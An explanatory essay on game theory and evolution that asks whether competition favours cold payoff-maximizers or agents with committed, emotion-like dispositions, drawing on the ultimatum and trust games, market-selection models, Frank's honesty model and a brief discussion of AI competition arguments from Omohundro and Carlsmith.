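# Does competition favour cold payoff-maximizers or agents with committed, emotion-like dispositions?

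## What is being compared, and in which games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. One of its lasting questions is what kind of agent does best under competition. An agent could always take the most profitable action available, or it could have fixed tendencies, such as a readiness to retaliate or to keep its word, that sometimes make it act at a loss. One view holds that competition removes the agents that take such losses. Another holds that those agents do better, because others treat them with more care or trust. A third holds that an agent intent on profit would see this advantage and find a way to commit itself to the same behaviour. The question applies to animals, people and firms, and to AI systems that trade or bargain with one another.

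The ultimatum game gives a concrete case of acting at a loss. One player, the proposer, offers to divide a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, each takes the share on offer, but if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who refuses a share therefore gives up money, and the only result is that the proposer gets nothing either. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment with this game in 1982, using sums of 4 or 10 German marks. Falk, in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, reports that when experienced players took part a week later, responders refused 5 of 21 offers, although all but one of the offers were above one mark. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* reports that almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers refused offers of 30%.

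### Two kinds of agent

This report compares agents by material payoff, the quantity that determines which types of agent become more common. Depending on the setting, this is offspring, money, market share or, for software, copies. An agent may want something other than material payoff.

A cold maximizer is an agent that at every choice takes the action that it expects will bring it the highest material payoff from then on. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, call the assumption that people behave this way material opportunism, and they describe responders who refuse a positive offer as burning money. A patient cold maximizer will retaliate against a partner it will meet again if retaliating is profitable in the long run. It responds to a past insult or favour only insofar as the response improves its future payoff.

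A committed disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way even when another action would pay more at that moment. This report calls such a tendency "emotion-like" if it affects behaviour the way anger, guilt or loyalty does in people, whether or not the agent feels anything. For example, a program that rejects every offer below half of the sum being divided would qualify.

Selfishness, calculation and lack of commitment are separate traits, though it is easy to combine them into a single character, the scheming egoist who keeps no promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives an example of two saints who care only about hungry children, one about those in Calcutta and the other about those in Bogota. An aid agency asks each to nominate a city. It gives the most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's, and the least if each names her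 own. Whatever her colleague does, each saint gets more food to her own children by naming her own city, so both do, and the agency gives the least. If they had promised to name each other's cities, a saint who calculates afresh at the moment of choice would break her promise for the children's sake, so her colleague could not rely on it even though she is completely unselfish.

The same entry also describes the reverse case, a selfish agent under a bond. Two poachers plan to kill a rare antelope. One will drive it towards the other, who will shoot it, load it on a truck and, as promised, share the proceeds. But once the animal is on the truck, the shooter would do better to drive away alone. So the partner first fits the truck with an alarm that only the partner can switch off. The shooter is as greedy as before but now waits for the partner. The shooter even welcomes the alarm, because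 without it the partner would not join the hunt. An agent that arranges such a bond for itself precommits, meaning it restricts its own later choice so that others can rely on it or fear it.

Calculation does not separate the two kinds of agent either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, natural, cultural or market selection can produce behaviour that fits the theory of rational choice without any deliberation, so a cold maximizer might never deliberate, while a committed agent can calculate very well. Since the 1950s economists have commonly followed Paul Samuelson in using "utility" for whatever an agent's choices consistently make more probable. In that sense, a responder who would rather have nothing than 1 euro out of 4 maximizes utility by refusing, though not money. Güth and Kocher accordingly take refusals as evidence against material opportunism, but not against rationality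 in a broader sense. Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, recall that Amartya Sen's 1977 critique of rational choice theory depended on separating narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment as motives.

The cold maximizer, as defined, acts selfishly and is not bound by commitments. The dispute is about its lack of commitment. A committed agent can have equally selfish aims, and may well have them in the ultimatum game.

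### Two games over a few euros

Backward induction is the standard way to predict what cold maximizers will do when they move in turn. It starts with what the last player would do at the final move and works back to the first move, assuming that everyone correctly foresees the later moves.

*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) applies it to an ultimatum game over 4 euros. The proposer offers a whole number of euros, and the responder then accepts or rejects. A cold responder accepts any offer of 1 or more, because that beats nothing, and might accept or reject an offer of 0, because the responder gets nothing either way. The proposer foresees this and offers 0 or 1, so the responder gets at most 1 euro.

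Now give the responder a disposition to refuse anything below 2, and let the proposer know about it.

| Offer to the responder | Proposer earns, facing a cold responder | Proposer earns, facing a responder who refuses less than 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 or 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The proposer's best offer is now 2. A proposer who cares only about money will offer that much if he correctly predicts what the responder would refuse, so the responder never has to refuse anything. A responder who refuses everything below 3 would earn even more, because the proposer would then do best to offer 3 and keep 1. But the players have only 4 euros to divide, so the responder gains only what the proposer gives up, and both lose if the responder ever has to refuse an offer. The gain also assumes that the proposer cannot choose a different responder. Akdeniz and van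 Veelen observe that proposers who can choose their partners prefer those who refuse less.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player would gain by changing only their own. "Offer 2" together with "refuse anything below 2" is a Nash equilibrium of this game, even between cold maximizers. Güth and Kocher point out that every other division of the money can also be a Nash equilibrium outcome, because for any division there is a refusal threshold that would support it. Backward induction eliminates nearly all of these equilibria because they depend on a threat to refuse low but positive offers. A proposer can ignore that threat if they know the responder is cold and would not carry it out, but has to take it seriously from a committed responder, who would refuse.

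In the trust game, commitment raises the players' combined payoff. A trustor has 3 euros and either keeps them or sends them all to a trustee. The money doubles on the way, so the trustee receives 6 euros and can return 0, 2, 4 or 6. A cold trustee would return nothing. The trustor foresees this and keeps the 3 euros, so the trustee gets 0. If the trustor knows that the trustee has a habit of returning 4, the trustor sends the money and ends with 4 euros instead of 3, while the trustee ends with 2 instead of 0.

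A habit of returning only 2 would not have worked, because the trustor would do better to keep the original 3. Partner choice also has the opposite effect in this game, since a trustor who can pick among several trustees will choose the one who returns 4. Refusing poor offers and returning money are both committed dispositions, but when people can choose their partners, an agent who habitually refuses poor offers loses partners, while a reliable trustee gains them.

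### The prisoner's dilemma and selection

Much of the theory on the evolution of cooperation concerns a different game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which neither player sees the other's move before choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) introduces it with a story about two robbers in separate cells. Each can go free by confessing if the other stays silent, but if both confess, both do worse than if both had stayed silent. Staying silent is called cooperating, and confessing is called defecting. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting then gives a player 1 more whatever the other does, so both defect, which is the only Nash equilibrium, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have got if both had cooperated. The two saints were also in a prisoner's dilemma,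 so the definition doesn't require the players to be selfish.

A disposition to cooperate unconditionally doesn't benefit a player here, even if everybody knows about it. The other player still gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Only a disposition to cooperate with those who will do the same could change which choice is more profitable for the other player. This is one reason to study commitment in games other than the prisoner's dilemma. Akdeniz and van Veelen give another, arguing that the behaviour that can evolve in games where players move in turn, such as the two above, matches human morality much better, including its vengeful side.

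None of this yet involves competition between types. Selection is any process in which types with higher material payoff become more common, whether by birth, imitation, purchase or copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a simple rule that fits biological and cultural change alike:

$$p' = p \cdot \frac{W}{\overline{W}}$$

Here $p$ is a type's present share of the population, $p'$ its share in the next generation, $W$ the type's average payoff and $\overline{W}$ the average payoff of everyone. If players in the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above are paired at random, and half of them cooperate at first, cooperators average 1, defectors 2 and the whole population 1.5. The cooperators' share therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and in the following generations to 1/6 and then 1/21. Defectors spread because they earn more than cooperators,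 but as they spread, the population's average payoff falls from 1.5 towards 1.

Biologists call the type that fills a population the resident and a rare new type a mutant. A type is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, it earns more than any rare mutant. John Maynard Smith and George Price popularized the concept in 1973, and Maynard Smith credited Price with the idea. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is stable because a defector among defectors gets 1, while a cooperating mutant gets 0. Cooperation is not stable, because cooperators get 2 from one another, while a defecting mutant among them gets 3.

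The full definition also deals with ties. A resident $\sigma$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every mutant $\mu$, either $\pi(\sigma \mid \sigma) > \pi(\mu \mid \sigma)$, or the two are equal and $\pi(\sigma \mid \mu) > \pi(\mu \mid \mu)$, where $\pi(x \mid y)$ is what type $x$ earns against type $y$. So if a mutant does as well against residents as they do against each other, residents must earn more against the mutant than it earns against its own kind. Ties come up easily with committed dispositions. If every proposer offers 2 euros out of 4, a responder who would refuse 1 and a responder who would take it earn the same, because nobody offers 1. Selection then favours neither, and the share of refusers can drift.

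### Paying for the act, profiting from the disposition

Responders who refuse offers below 2 euros spread in a population of cold responders if proposers can tell the two types apart, because proposers then offer the refusers 2 euros and the cold responders at most 1. If proposers cannot tell them apart and offer everyone 1 euro, a cold responder earns 1 euro, a refuser earns nothing, and the refusers die out.

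*A commitment account of norm externalisation* defines a commitment as a signal before play that makes a later action relatively more attractive to the sender and also leads the receiver to expect it. Either effect can occur without the other. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will answer any nuclear attack automatically but keeps it secret, so the machine commits the Soviet Union to retaliating without deterring anyone. A faker, meaning an agent that shows the signs of a committed disposition without having it, leads others to expect an action that it has no added reason to take. For example, a trustee who merely seemed reliable would collect 6 euros and keep them all.

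Economists since Thomas Schelling and Robert Frank have described this puzzle in terms of timing. Ex post, once the other player has acted, the committed act is a loss, since the trustee hands over 4 of the 6 euros and a responder who refuses 1 euro is 1 euro poorer. Ex ante, before the other player has acted, the trustee stands to gain 2 euros from the habit and the responder 1 or 2 euros from the threshold, because others know how they would act. Akdeniz and van Veelen call such behaviour "rationally irrational".

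## The case that payoff-maximizers win

If types of agent that earn higher payoffs become more common, competition should eliminate habits that cost money, such as refusing low offers or repaying someone who trusted them with money. Economists developed this argument for firms decades before AI researchers applied a similar one to AI systems, and they have learned much about when it fails.

### Firms that act as if they maximized profit

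Economic theory commonly assumes that firms maximize profit, but critics objected that managers know far too little to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, accepted the objection. Under uncertainty, a manager chooses between spreads of possible outcomes. If one plan has a higher average profit but also a greater risk of a large loss, it makes no sense to ask which plan is "the maximum". Alchian thought economists could still predict how industries behave, because only firms that make profits survive, whatever their managers intended.

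He asked readers to imagine thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will soon be, even though no traveller planned anything. Likewise, suppose wages rise and no business adjusts its workforce. Firms that already used little labour relative to their capital now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up using less labour, as if managers had calculated the right response.

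Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that natural selection "helps to validate" the assumption of profit maximization (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007). He reasoned that a business prospers and expands when it acts as an informed profit-maximizer would, even if it does so by habit or chance. Otherwise it loses resources and can survive only with outside money. Stephen Enke had argued in 1951 that where firms actively compete, only those that come close to the best possible result survive in the long run.

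Alchian's own claim was weaker. In his account a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, "even if all the competitors loaf". The survivors may therefore be far from maximizing profit, and competition cannot favour a type of firm that nobody has founded. He also gave luck a large role. He borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians toss coins in pairs, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if heirs took over, about a dozen would still be playing after a thousand years. A firm that has lasted a century may also have been lucky, and one can't tell without knowing how many firms started out with it and what risks they took.

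None of this requires the surviving firms to be cold. A manager who sues every imitator out of anger does as well as one who has calculated that lawsuits deter imitators, as long as suing is profitable. The cold maximizer has an advantage when conditions change. If lawsuits stop deterring imitators, the calculating manager stops suing, while the angry one keeps spending money on lawsuits. Alchian made a similar point about business conventions such as a customary markup on costs. Firms adopt these conventions because successful firms seem to follow them, but success often depends on dropping a convention at the right time.

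### Copying what works

Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems will tend towards economic rationality. He relied on a result from microeconomics that an agent will, in some situations, lose resources and get nothing in return unless its choices are consistent enough to count as maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Suppose a program prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap an item for one it prefers. A trader can repeat this cycle of swaps indefinitely, and the program loses 3 cents each time it gets back to the item it started with. Omohundro expected AI systems that can improve themselves to remove such flaws from their own design.

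Omohundro's argument counts against inconsistent preferences, but a committed agent can have consistent ones. A responder who refuses every offer below 2 euros can rank all outcomes consistently, so no trader can exploit that responder through a cycle of trades. Selection may still remove such responders, but only if low offers are common enough. Omohundro himself made an exception to his argument for threats.

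A more direct argument is that a flexible agent can copy whatever works and drop it when it stops working. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called a version of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained and criticized it in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* On this assumption, an agent with good aims has no built-in disadvantage. A utilitarian and an AI system that wants only paperclips can gather resources, fight and bargain in the same ways, and they differ only in what they make with the resources at the end.

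Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false, and several of his reasons favour cold maximizers over committed agents. An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal cannot copy a rival that is willing to. An agent that reflects on whether its strategy is cruel may fall behind one that does not. Copying is therefore easier for the cold maximizer, which can keep its promises while doing so benefits it and, unlike a committed promise-keeper, break them when that would benefit it more.

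But the cold maximizer copies only conduct in this way, and a commitment is profitable partly because others can rely on it. In the trust game, a cold trustee would keep the money once it arrived, so a trustor who knows the trustee is cold never sends any. To profit, the cold trustee must either be mistaken for a reliable one or give up its freedom to keep the money, and that freedom was supposed to be its advantage.

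### Agents that want only to grow

Carlsmith's hardest case is an agent he calls a locust, which values growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximizer wants resources in order to make something with them, so it has a reason not to waste them. A locust that reached a new galaxy might burn all of it to get to the next one slightly faster. If burning galaxies for speed wins territory, an agent that wants to use a galaxy for anything else cannot copy the locust without destroying the resources it wanted to use.

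Bargaining with locusts doesn't help either. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximizer in an arms race would both rather spend less on weapons, so they have a reason to agree on limits. Locusts lack that reason because they like building weapons. Carlsmith compares cooperating with them to cooperating with a program that always defects.

Locusts look like the purest cold maximizers because they want the growth that selection rewards, but they are also committed to consuming as fast as possible. A locust would therefore refuse a treaty that an agent seeking the most resources in the long run would sign. Others might give way to a locust because they cannot persuade it, or they might combine against it. Carlsmith considers banning the creation of such agents or limiting their growth, although he finds the amount of control this would take frightening.

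He doesn't claim to know that locusts would win. The answer depends partly on whether burning resources increases speed and on how few resources an owner would need to defend a galaxy. He also doubts that one can rank agents on a single scale of competitiveness, because the ranking may contain loops, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Who survives in models of markets

The clearest result in favour of maximizers comes from economic models of which investors survive in a market. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied traders who hold different beliefs about the future. They showed that traders with correct beliefs drive out traders with wrong ones if all the traders are equally patient, the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, and markets are complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible event.

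A simple betting game shows how a trader with accurate beliefs can take wealth from an optimist. The two start with equal wealth and bet repeatedly on a fair coin. In each round, both divide all their money between heads and tails according to how likely they think each is, then split the pot in proportion to what each bet on the side that came up. The accurate trader puts 50% on heads and the optimist puts 70%. Each head multiplies the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the optimist's by 5/7, and each tail multiplies it by 5/3. One of each multiplies it by 25/21, a gain of 19%. After ten heads and ten tails, the accurate trader is nearly six times as rich as the optimist.

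In these economies survival depends on patience and accurate beliefs, and a trader's attitude to risk makes no difference. The result supports the part of the case about mistakes, since an agent that misjudges the world is less likely to survive. It is much weaker evidence about commitment, because these traders deal with one another through market prices, and a trader's character does not affect the terms they get.

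The result can also fail when markets are incomplete. As Blume and Easley explain in their 2007 survey, overoptimistic traders may push up the price of an asset so far that rational traders prefer to spend more now and save less. This choice is best by their own standards, but they save so little that they eventually vanish from the market.

Accurate beliefs are also not enough if an agent maximizes the wrong quantity. Suppose an agent can bet any part of its money at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If it always takes the highest expected payoff in money, it will stake everything on heads in every round, which raises its expected wealth by 20% each time. But it will be ruined the first time the coin lands tails, and it has a 0.6% chance of lasting ten rounds. If it instead follows the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected growth rate of wealth, it stakes only a fifth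 of its money each round, and its wealth typically grows by about 2% a round.

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, found a similar problem with firms. In their model, a firm's earnings vary at random, and its manager decides how much to pay out to investors and how much to keep as capital. The firm goes bankrupt if its capital falls to zero. Profit is the expected total of the payouts, with later ones counting for less. Extra capital adds less and less to earnings, so above a certain level investors gain more from taking money out than from leaving it in. A manager who maximizes profit therefore pays out everything above that level. This caps the firm's capital, and Dutta and Radner prove that a run of losses is certain to bankrupt the firm eventually.

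A manager who pays out at a steady rate below average earnings has some chance of keeping the firm in business forever. Investors may fund such a firm if its return, though below the maximum, still matches what they could get elsewhere. If new firms behave in sufficiently varied ways, almost all the firms left after a long time will not have maximized profit.

A defender of the cold maximizer could reply that the bankrupt manager was maximizing the wrong thing. If firms become common by surviving, survival is part of their material payoff, and a manager who cared about it would have kept a larger reserve. That seems right, but it weakens Friedman's argument. He was defending the assumption that firms maximize profit, which economists can define without knowing which firms survive. The reply replaces that assumption with the claim that survivors do whatever helps them survive, which is less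 likely to be wrong but predicts much less.

The argument is stronger in a model without random earnings, where firms can grow only by reinvesting what they earn. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, show that a profit-maximizing firm will then drive out a firm with consistently lower returns, provided that their owners are equally patient and that the weaker firm's returns do not rise with its size. But as capital moves to the more profitable firms, output and prices change, and so does the ranking of firms by profitability. The economy can therefore cycle endlessly, with firms never reaching the output that standard theory predicts. When firms can also raise money from investors, investors with mistaken expectations may keep unprofitable firms going and, in some cases, grow richer.

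### Getting ahead by hurting a rival

When a firm has only a few competitors, it can also get ahead by reducing their profits. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm with market power may give up some of its own profit and cost its profit-maximizing rivals even more. The firm is then less likely to survive than if it had maximized profit, but more likely to survive than its rivals.

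*Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) includes a model of two competing firms that can illustrate this with small numbers. Suppose each firm's profit per unit is 12 euros minus 1 euro for every unit the two firms make in total. A firm that makes $x$ units while its rival makes $y$ therefore earns $x(12 - x - y)$ euros.

| Firm A makes | Firm B makes | A earns | B earns |
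|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 15 | 12 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |

If both firms maximize profit, each makes 4 units and earns 16 euros. If A makes 5 instead, its profit falls by 1 euro and B's falls by 4. This is worse for A's owner, but it helps A survive if the market will eventually have room only for the richer firm. If B does the same, they can end up making 6 units each and earning nothing.

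B makes 4 units in both cases, so A's strategy doesn't depend on changing B's behaviour. It works because B is A's only competitor. Suppose instead that there are several separate markets, each with two firms, and only A makes 5 units. A still earns 15 and its rival 12, but every firm in the other markets earns 16. With four firms in all, the other three average 14.67, so A is still ahead, but with six firms the other five average 15.20 and A falls behind. Alger and Weibull report more generally that in many settings where preferences are hidden, pure material self-interest is evolutionarily stable only if the population is large enough.

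### When the rival knows what it faces

In the table, A earns 12 euros by making 6 units if B makes 4, which is less than the 16 it could have earned. But if B knows in advance that A will make 6 units whatever happens, B's best response is to make 3, and A earns 18. A could then earn 20.25 by cutting its output to 4.5 units, but if B had expected that cut, it would have made more than 3. A profits from its commitment to making 6 units only because B believes it.

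Alger and Weibull describe how Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd used a model of this kind in 1987 to explain why an owner might not want a manager to maximize profit. The owner pays the manager partly for sales and lets the rival firm know. The manager then produces more, the rival produces less, and the owner's profit rises. If both owners do this, both firms produce too much, and with the numbers above each earns 11.52 euros instead of 16. But if one owner then went back to rewarding only profit, that owner would earn just 10.24 euros. Alger and Weibull see this as a reason for caution about Friedman's claim, because the managers of successful firms may not be trying to maximize profit.

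The same reasoning gives the assumption on which the general case for cold maximizers depends. Let $\pi(x, y)$ be the material payoff to an agent that does $x$ while others do $y$. If others do $y$ regardless of whom they are dealing with, an agent with a disposition to do $x'$ cannot earn more than a cold maximizer, who picks the best $x$:

$$\max_x \pi(x, y) \geq \pi(x', y)$$

If others do $y'$ when they meet the committed agent, though, the committed agent's payoff is $\pi(x', y')$, which may be higher than anything the cold maximizer can get. The case for cold maximizers therefore depends on others not changing their behaviour in response to the kind of agent they face. With only a few competitors, it also depends on nobody being able to get ahead by hurting the rest.

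Both assumptions are reasonable for a farmer who sells wheat at the going price, because buyers have no reason to care how the farmer would react to being cheated. They are much less reasonable for two firms that share a market, or for a lender and a borrower, because each side has good reason to find out what the other would do.

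## The case that committed dispositions win

When others adjust to the kind of agent they face, an agent can gain by being unable to do what would benefit it most at the moment. Thomas Schelling made this argument about threats and promises in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Robert Frank retells one of Schelling's examples in *Passions within Reason* (1988). A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to release his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises not to, but both know he will have no reason to keep the promise once he is free, so the kidnapper reluctantly decides to kill him.

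Schelling suggested that the victim confess to the kidnapper something he has done that would expose him to blackmail or, if there is nothing to confess, do something of the kind in front of him. The kidnapper can then ruin the victim if he talks. Because the victim can no longer go to the police safely, the kidnapper can let him live.

The same reasoning applies to threats. A driver who speeds up before an intersection soon cannot stop in time, so another driver who sees this has to give way. Schelling later listed speeding up among several ways to commit oneself, along with filing a lawsuit and taking a public position. In *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, Fessler and Quintelier quote the last item on his list as "Emotionally, one becomes obsessed".

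Fessler and Quintelier classify commitments by whether the deterrent to backing out is external, like the penalty for early withdrawal from a retirement account, or internal, like the shame of breaking a resolution. They object to Frank calling emotions "commitment devices", because the term splits a person into a strategist and a separate self that has the feelings. Their objection to the wording is fair, since people do not usually choose to get angry, but the evolutionary argument requires only that people who get angry or feel guilty end up with higher material payoffs than people who do not.

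### Anger, guilt and love

Frank credits several economists with versions of this idea, including Schelling in 1978, George Akerlof in 1983 and Jack Hirshleifer soon afterwards. Hirshleifer's thesis is in the title of his paper, *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. Threats and promises need a guarantor because carrying them out requires some sacrifice. Anger can back a threat, and guilt or gratitude can back a promise.

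Frank uses the example of a stolen briefcase to show how anger can deter theft. Jones owns a leather briefcase worth 200 dollars, and Smith wants it. If Smith steals it and Jones presses charges, Jones gets the briefcase back and Smith spends 60 days in jail, but the day in court costs Jones 300 dollars in lost earnings. Jones is about to move to a distant city, so he gains nothing from a reputation for toughness. If Jones were a cold payoff-maximizer, he would let the matter drop, and if Smith knew this, he could steal the briefcase safely. But if Smith knows that Jones would be furious and go to court whatever it cost him, Smith leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones keeps it without losing any earnings.

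An angry owner can lose more than a cold one if some thieves don't know about his temper. Each theft costs a cold owner $200 and an angry owner $300, so the angry owner loses less overall only if his temper deters more than a third of the thieves who would have robbed a cold one.

Guilt can lead people to keep their promises. If a trustee in the trust game would find the guilt of keeping everything worse than losing 4 euros, they aren't tempted to cheat. Frank argues that love works similarly, and that egoists often do worse in personal relationships than people who love, even in material terms. A person has reason not to give up a job or move abroad for a partner who will leave as soon as someone better appears.

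Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, modelled anger that depends on what a person had expected. In their model, this anger can commit people to threats they have made. They then ran an experiment in which only some participants could send a message, asked participants about their beliefs, and report that the results support the model.

When deterrence fails, these emotions can be ruinous. Frank describes the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys, two families on the Kentucky-West Virginia border who took revenge on each other for more than 35 years. Either family could have ended the killing by not retaliating for the latest attack. Both families were visibly ready to take revenge, but this did not deter the next attack. The briefcase example avoids this problem because Smith has no temper of his own.

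Emotions may also help people act in their own long-term interest. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, says that in Frank's account, guilt and anger help offset impatience. An impatient merchant may cheat a customer today even though the harm to his reputation will cost him more later, and guilt can stop him. A patient cold maximizer would stay honest without guilt, and Collins thinks Frank undervalues such calculation. A committed disposition makes a difference only where cheating would be profitable even in the long run, so Frank's model covers people who meet once and cannot punish each other.

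### Frank's model of honest and dishonest people

Frank (1987) asked in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* whether honest people could survive in competition with cheats. In his model, honest people never cheat a partner in a joint venture, even when nobody could punish them, while dishonest people always cheat. Any two people can either enter a venture that depends on trust or do a more limited job in which each can watch the other.

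Uno (鵜野, 2021), in *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, a Japanese review of Frank's paper, works the model through with evenly spaced payoffs. If the lowest is 1, a person earns the following from a venture that depends on trust:

| | Partner is honest | Partner is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Honest person earns | 3 | 1 |
| Dishonest person earns | 4 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The limited job pays each person 2, whoever the partner is.

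If everyone could see perfectly who was honest, honest people would work with one another and earn 3, while dishonest people would be left with each other and earn 2, so they would die out. If nobody could tell who was honest and everyone entered ventures that required trust, honesty would decline, as cooperation does among randomly paired players.

Frank's model covers the cases in between. Each person gives off a signal, such as a tone of voice or a blush, that says something about their character without settling it. Uno turns the signal into a score. Honest people score between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, and dishonest people between 0 and 4, with an average of 2. A score above 4 proves that someone is honest, but only 14% of honest people have one. For other scores, the probability that a person with score $S$ is honest is

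$$\Pr(H \mid S) = \frac{h f_H(S)}{h f_H(S) + (1-h) f_D(S)}$$

where $h$ is the share of honest people in the population, and $f_H(S)$ and $f_D(S)$ measure how common the score is among honest and dishonest people. If half the population is honest, someone with a score of 3 is honest with a probability of 65%. If only 30% are honest, the same score gives 44%.

An honest person who enters a venture with a partner who is honest with probability $p$ expects to earn $3p + 1(1-p)$. The limited job pays 2, so the venture pays at least as much only if $p$ is at least one half. An honest person would therefore trust a partner whose score is 3 in the first population but not in the second.

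Everyone wants a partner with a high score, so the two people with the highest scores pair up, then the next two, and so on, until everyone has a partner with a score close to their own. A high score is valuable to honest and dishonest people alike.

Suppose a few honest mutants appear in a dishonest population. An honest person will take the risk only with someone who scores above 4. The 14% of honest people with such scores find one another and earn 3, while everyone else earns 2. Honest people then average 2.14 and dishonest people 2, so honesty spreads.

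In a population where nearly everyone is honest, people trust anyone who scores above 1. But 86% of dishonest people also score above 1, and each of them earns 4 by cheating an honest partner. Dishonest people average 3.72 while honest people earn 3, so dishonesty spreads. Each type does better when it is rare, so the population settles at a mixture, with just under half honest given these numbers.

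Frank then assumed that inspecting partners lowers a person's payoff. Uno sets the reduction at 0.25, a quarter of the lowest payoff. An honest person with an excellent score can inspect, find an equally convincing partner and end up with 2.75. Trusting a random partner instead brings $3h + 1(1-h)$, which is at least 2.75 once the honest share of the population, $h$, reaches 87.5%. Above that share nobody inspects, so dishonest people earn 1 more than honest ones and become more common until inspection is worthwhile again.

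With this cost, the stable mixture has between 50% and 60% honest people, slightly more than when inspection was free. One reason is that honest people who pay to inspect now require at least a 62.5% probability that a partner is honest, which excludes more dishonest people.

The model shows how honesty can survive, but honest people do not replace cheats. At the stable mixture, the two types earn the same. With Uno's numbers, both average about 2.1, far closer to the 2 everyone would earn if all were dishonest than to the 3 they would earn if all were honest. Cheats and the cost of guarding against them use up most of the possible gain.

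Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, points out that the model also leaves out dishonest people who show the signals of honest ones, and that such fakers would drive honest people to extinction. He defends Frank's wider theory by arguing that one emotion may cause both the visible sign and the honest conduct, in which case evolution could not remove the conduct and keep the sign.

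### Changing a partner's conduct or getting chosen

Jones benefits from anger because it changes what Smith does. Honest people in Frank's model benefit because other honest people choose them as partners. Their honesty doesn't change how partners behave, since a dishonest partner cheats in any case. Akdeniz and van Veelen treat these as separate ways for commitment to evolve, and the same disposition can be an advantage in one and a disadvantage in the other.

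In the ultimatum game, a responder benefits from being known to refuse less than 2 euros if proposers and responders are paired at random. If the proposer can instead choose a responder who accepts 1 euro, the tougher responder gets nothing, even though the threat to refuse is credible. But if two proposers compete for these two responders, whoever misses the easier one still does better by offering the tougher one 2 euros than by making no deal.

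Frank argues that people with a strong attachment to fairness do better in bargaining than pure egoists. This is plausible when neither side can easily replace the other, as with two neighbours who share a well, but much less plausible for one of fifty applicants for the same job.

Partner choice helps a reliable trustee, but it can reduce how much the trustee gains from being reliable. If trustees can return any amount, someone who always returns 5 of the 6 euros will take business from someone who returns 4. A third trustee could then promise 5.50. If trustors have many reliable trustees to choose from, most of the profit goes to the trustors. As in Frank's model, honest people gain most from their honesty when few others are honest.

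### Does commitment explain human conduct?

Akdeniz and van Veelen argue in the journal *Evolutionary Human Sciences* that commitment explains human morality better than the usual theories of cooperation. In a blog post about the paper, *The key to the evolution of morality was in Robert Frank's book* (2021), van Veelen admits that he had read Frank's book and found it convincing, but kept writing papers about the prisoner's dilemma. He now thinks a good theory has to explain why people cooperate more than other animals, and why they behave as they do in games such as the ultimatum game.

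One of the usual theories is kinship. A gene that makes its carrier help relatives can spread because the relatives often carry it too. Hamilton's rule predicts help when $rb > c$, where $r$ is the relatedness of the helper and the recipient, $b$ the benefit to the recipient and $c$ the cost to the helper. But Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that members of hunter-gatherer groups are about as closely related as chimpanzees or gorillas are in theirs. Relatives who live close together also compete for the same food and space, which can cancel the advantage of helping them.

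Kinship also predicts the wrong behaviour in the ultimatum game. A responder who refuses 1 euro out of 4 gives up 1 euro to make the proposer lose 3. Someone who values the proposer's payoff, even a little, would never do this. Spite would explain the refusal, but spiteful people would not return money in the trust game. Hamilton's rule gives a single degree of concern for a given partner, regardless of who is ahead.

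Repetition is another common explanation, since people who will meet again can reward help and punish cheating. However, many animals meet repeatedly, and people also cooperate and refuse poor offers in experiments where they meet only once. Some researchers reply that encounters with strangers were once so rare that people never evolved to treat them differently. Akdeniz and van Veelen answer that participants can tell quite accurately whether a game is likely to continue. A cautious cheat could also defect at the first meeting and cooperate only if there was a second.

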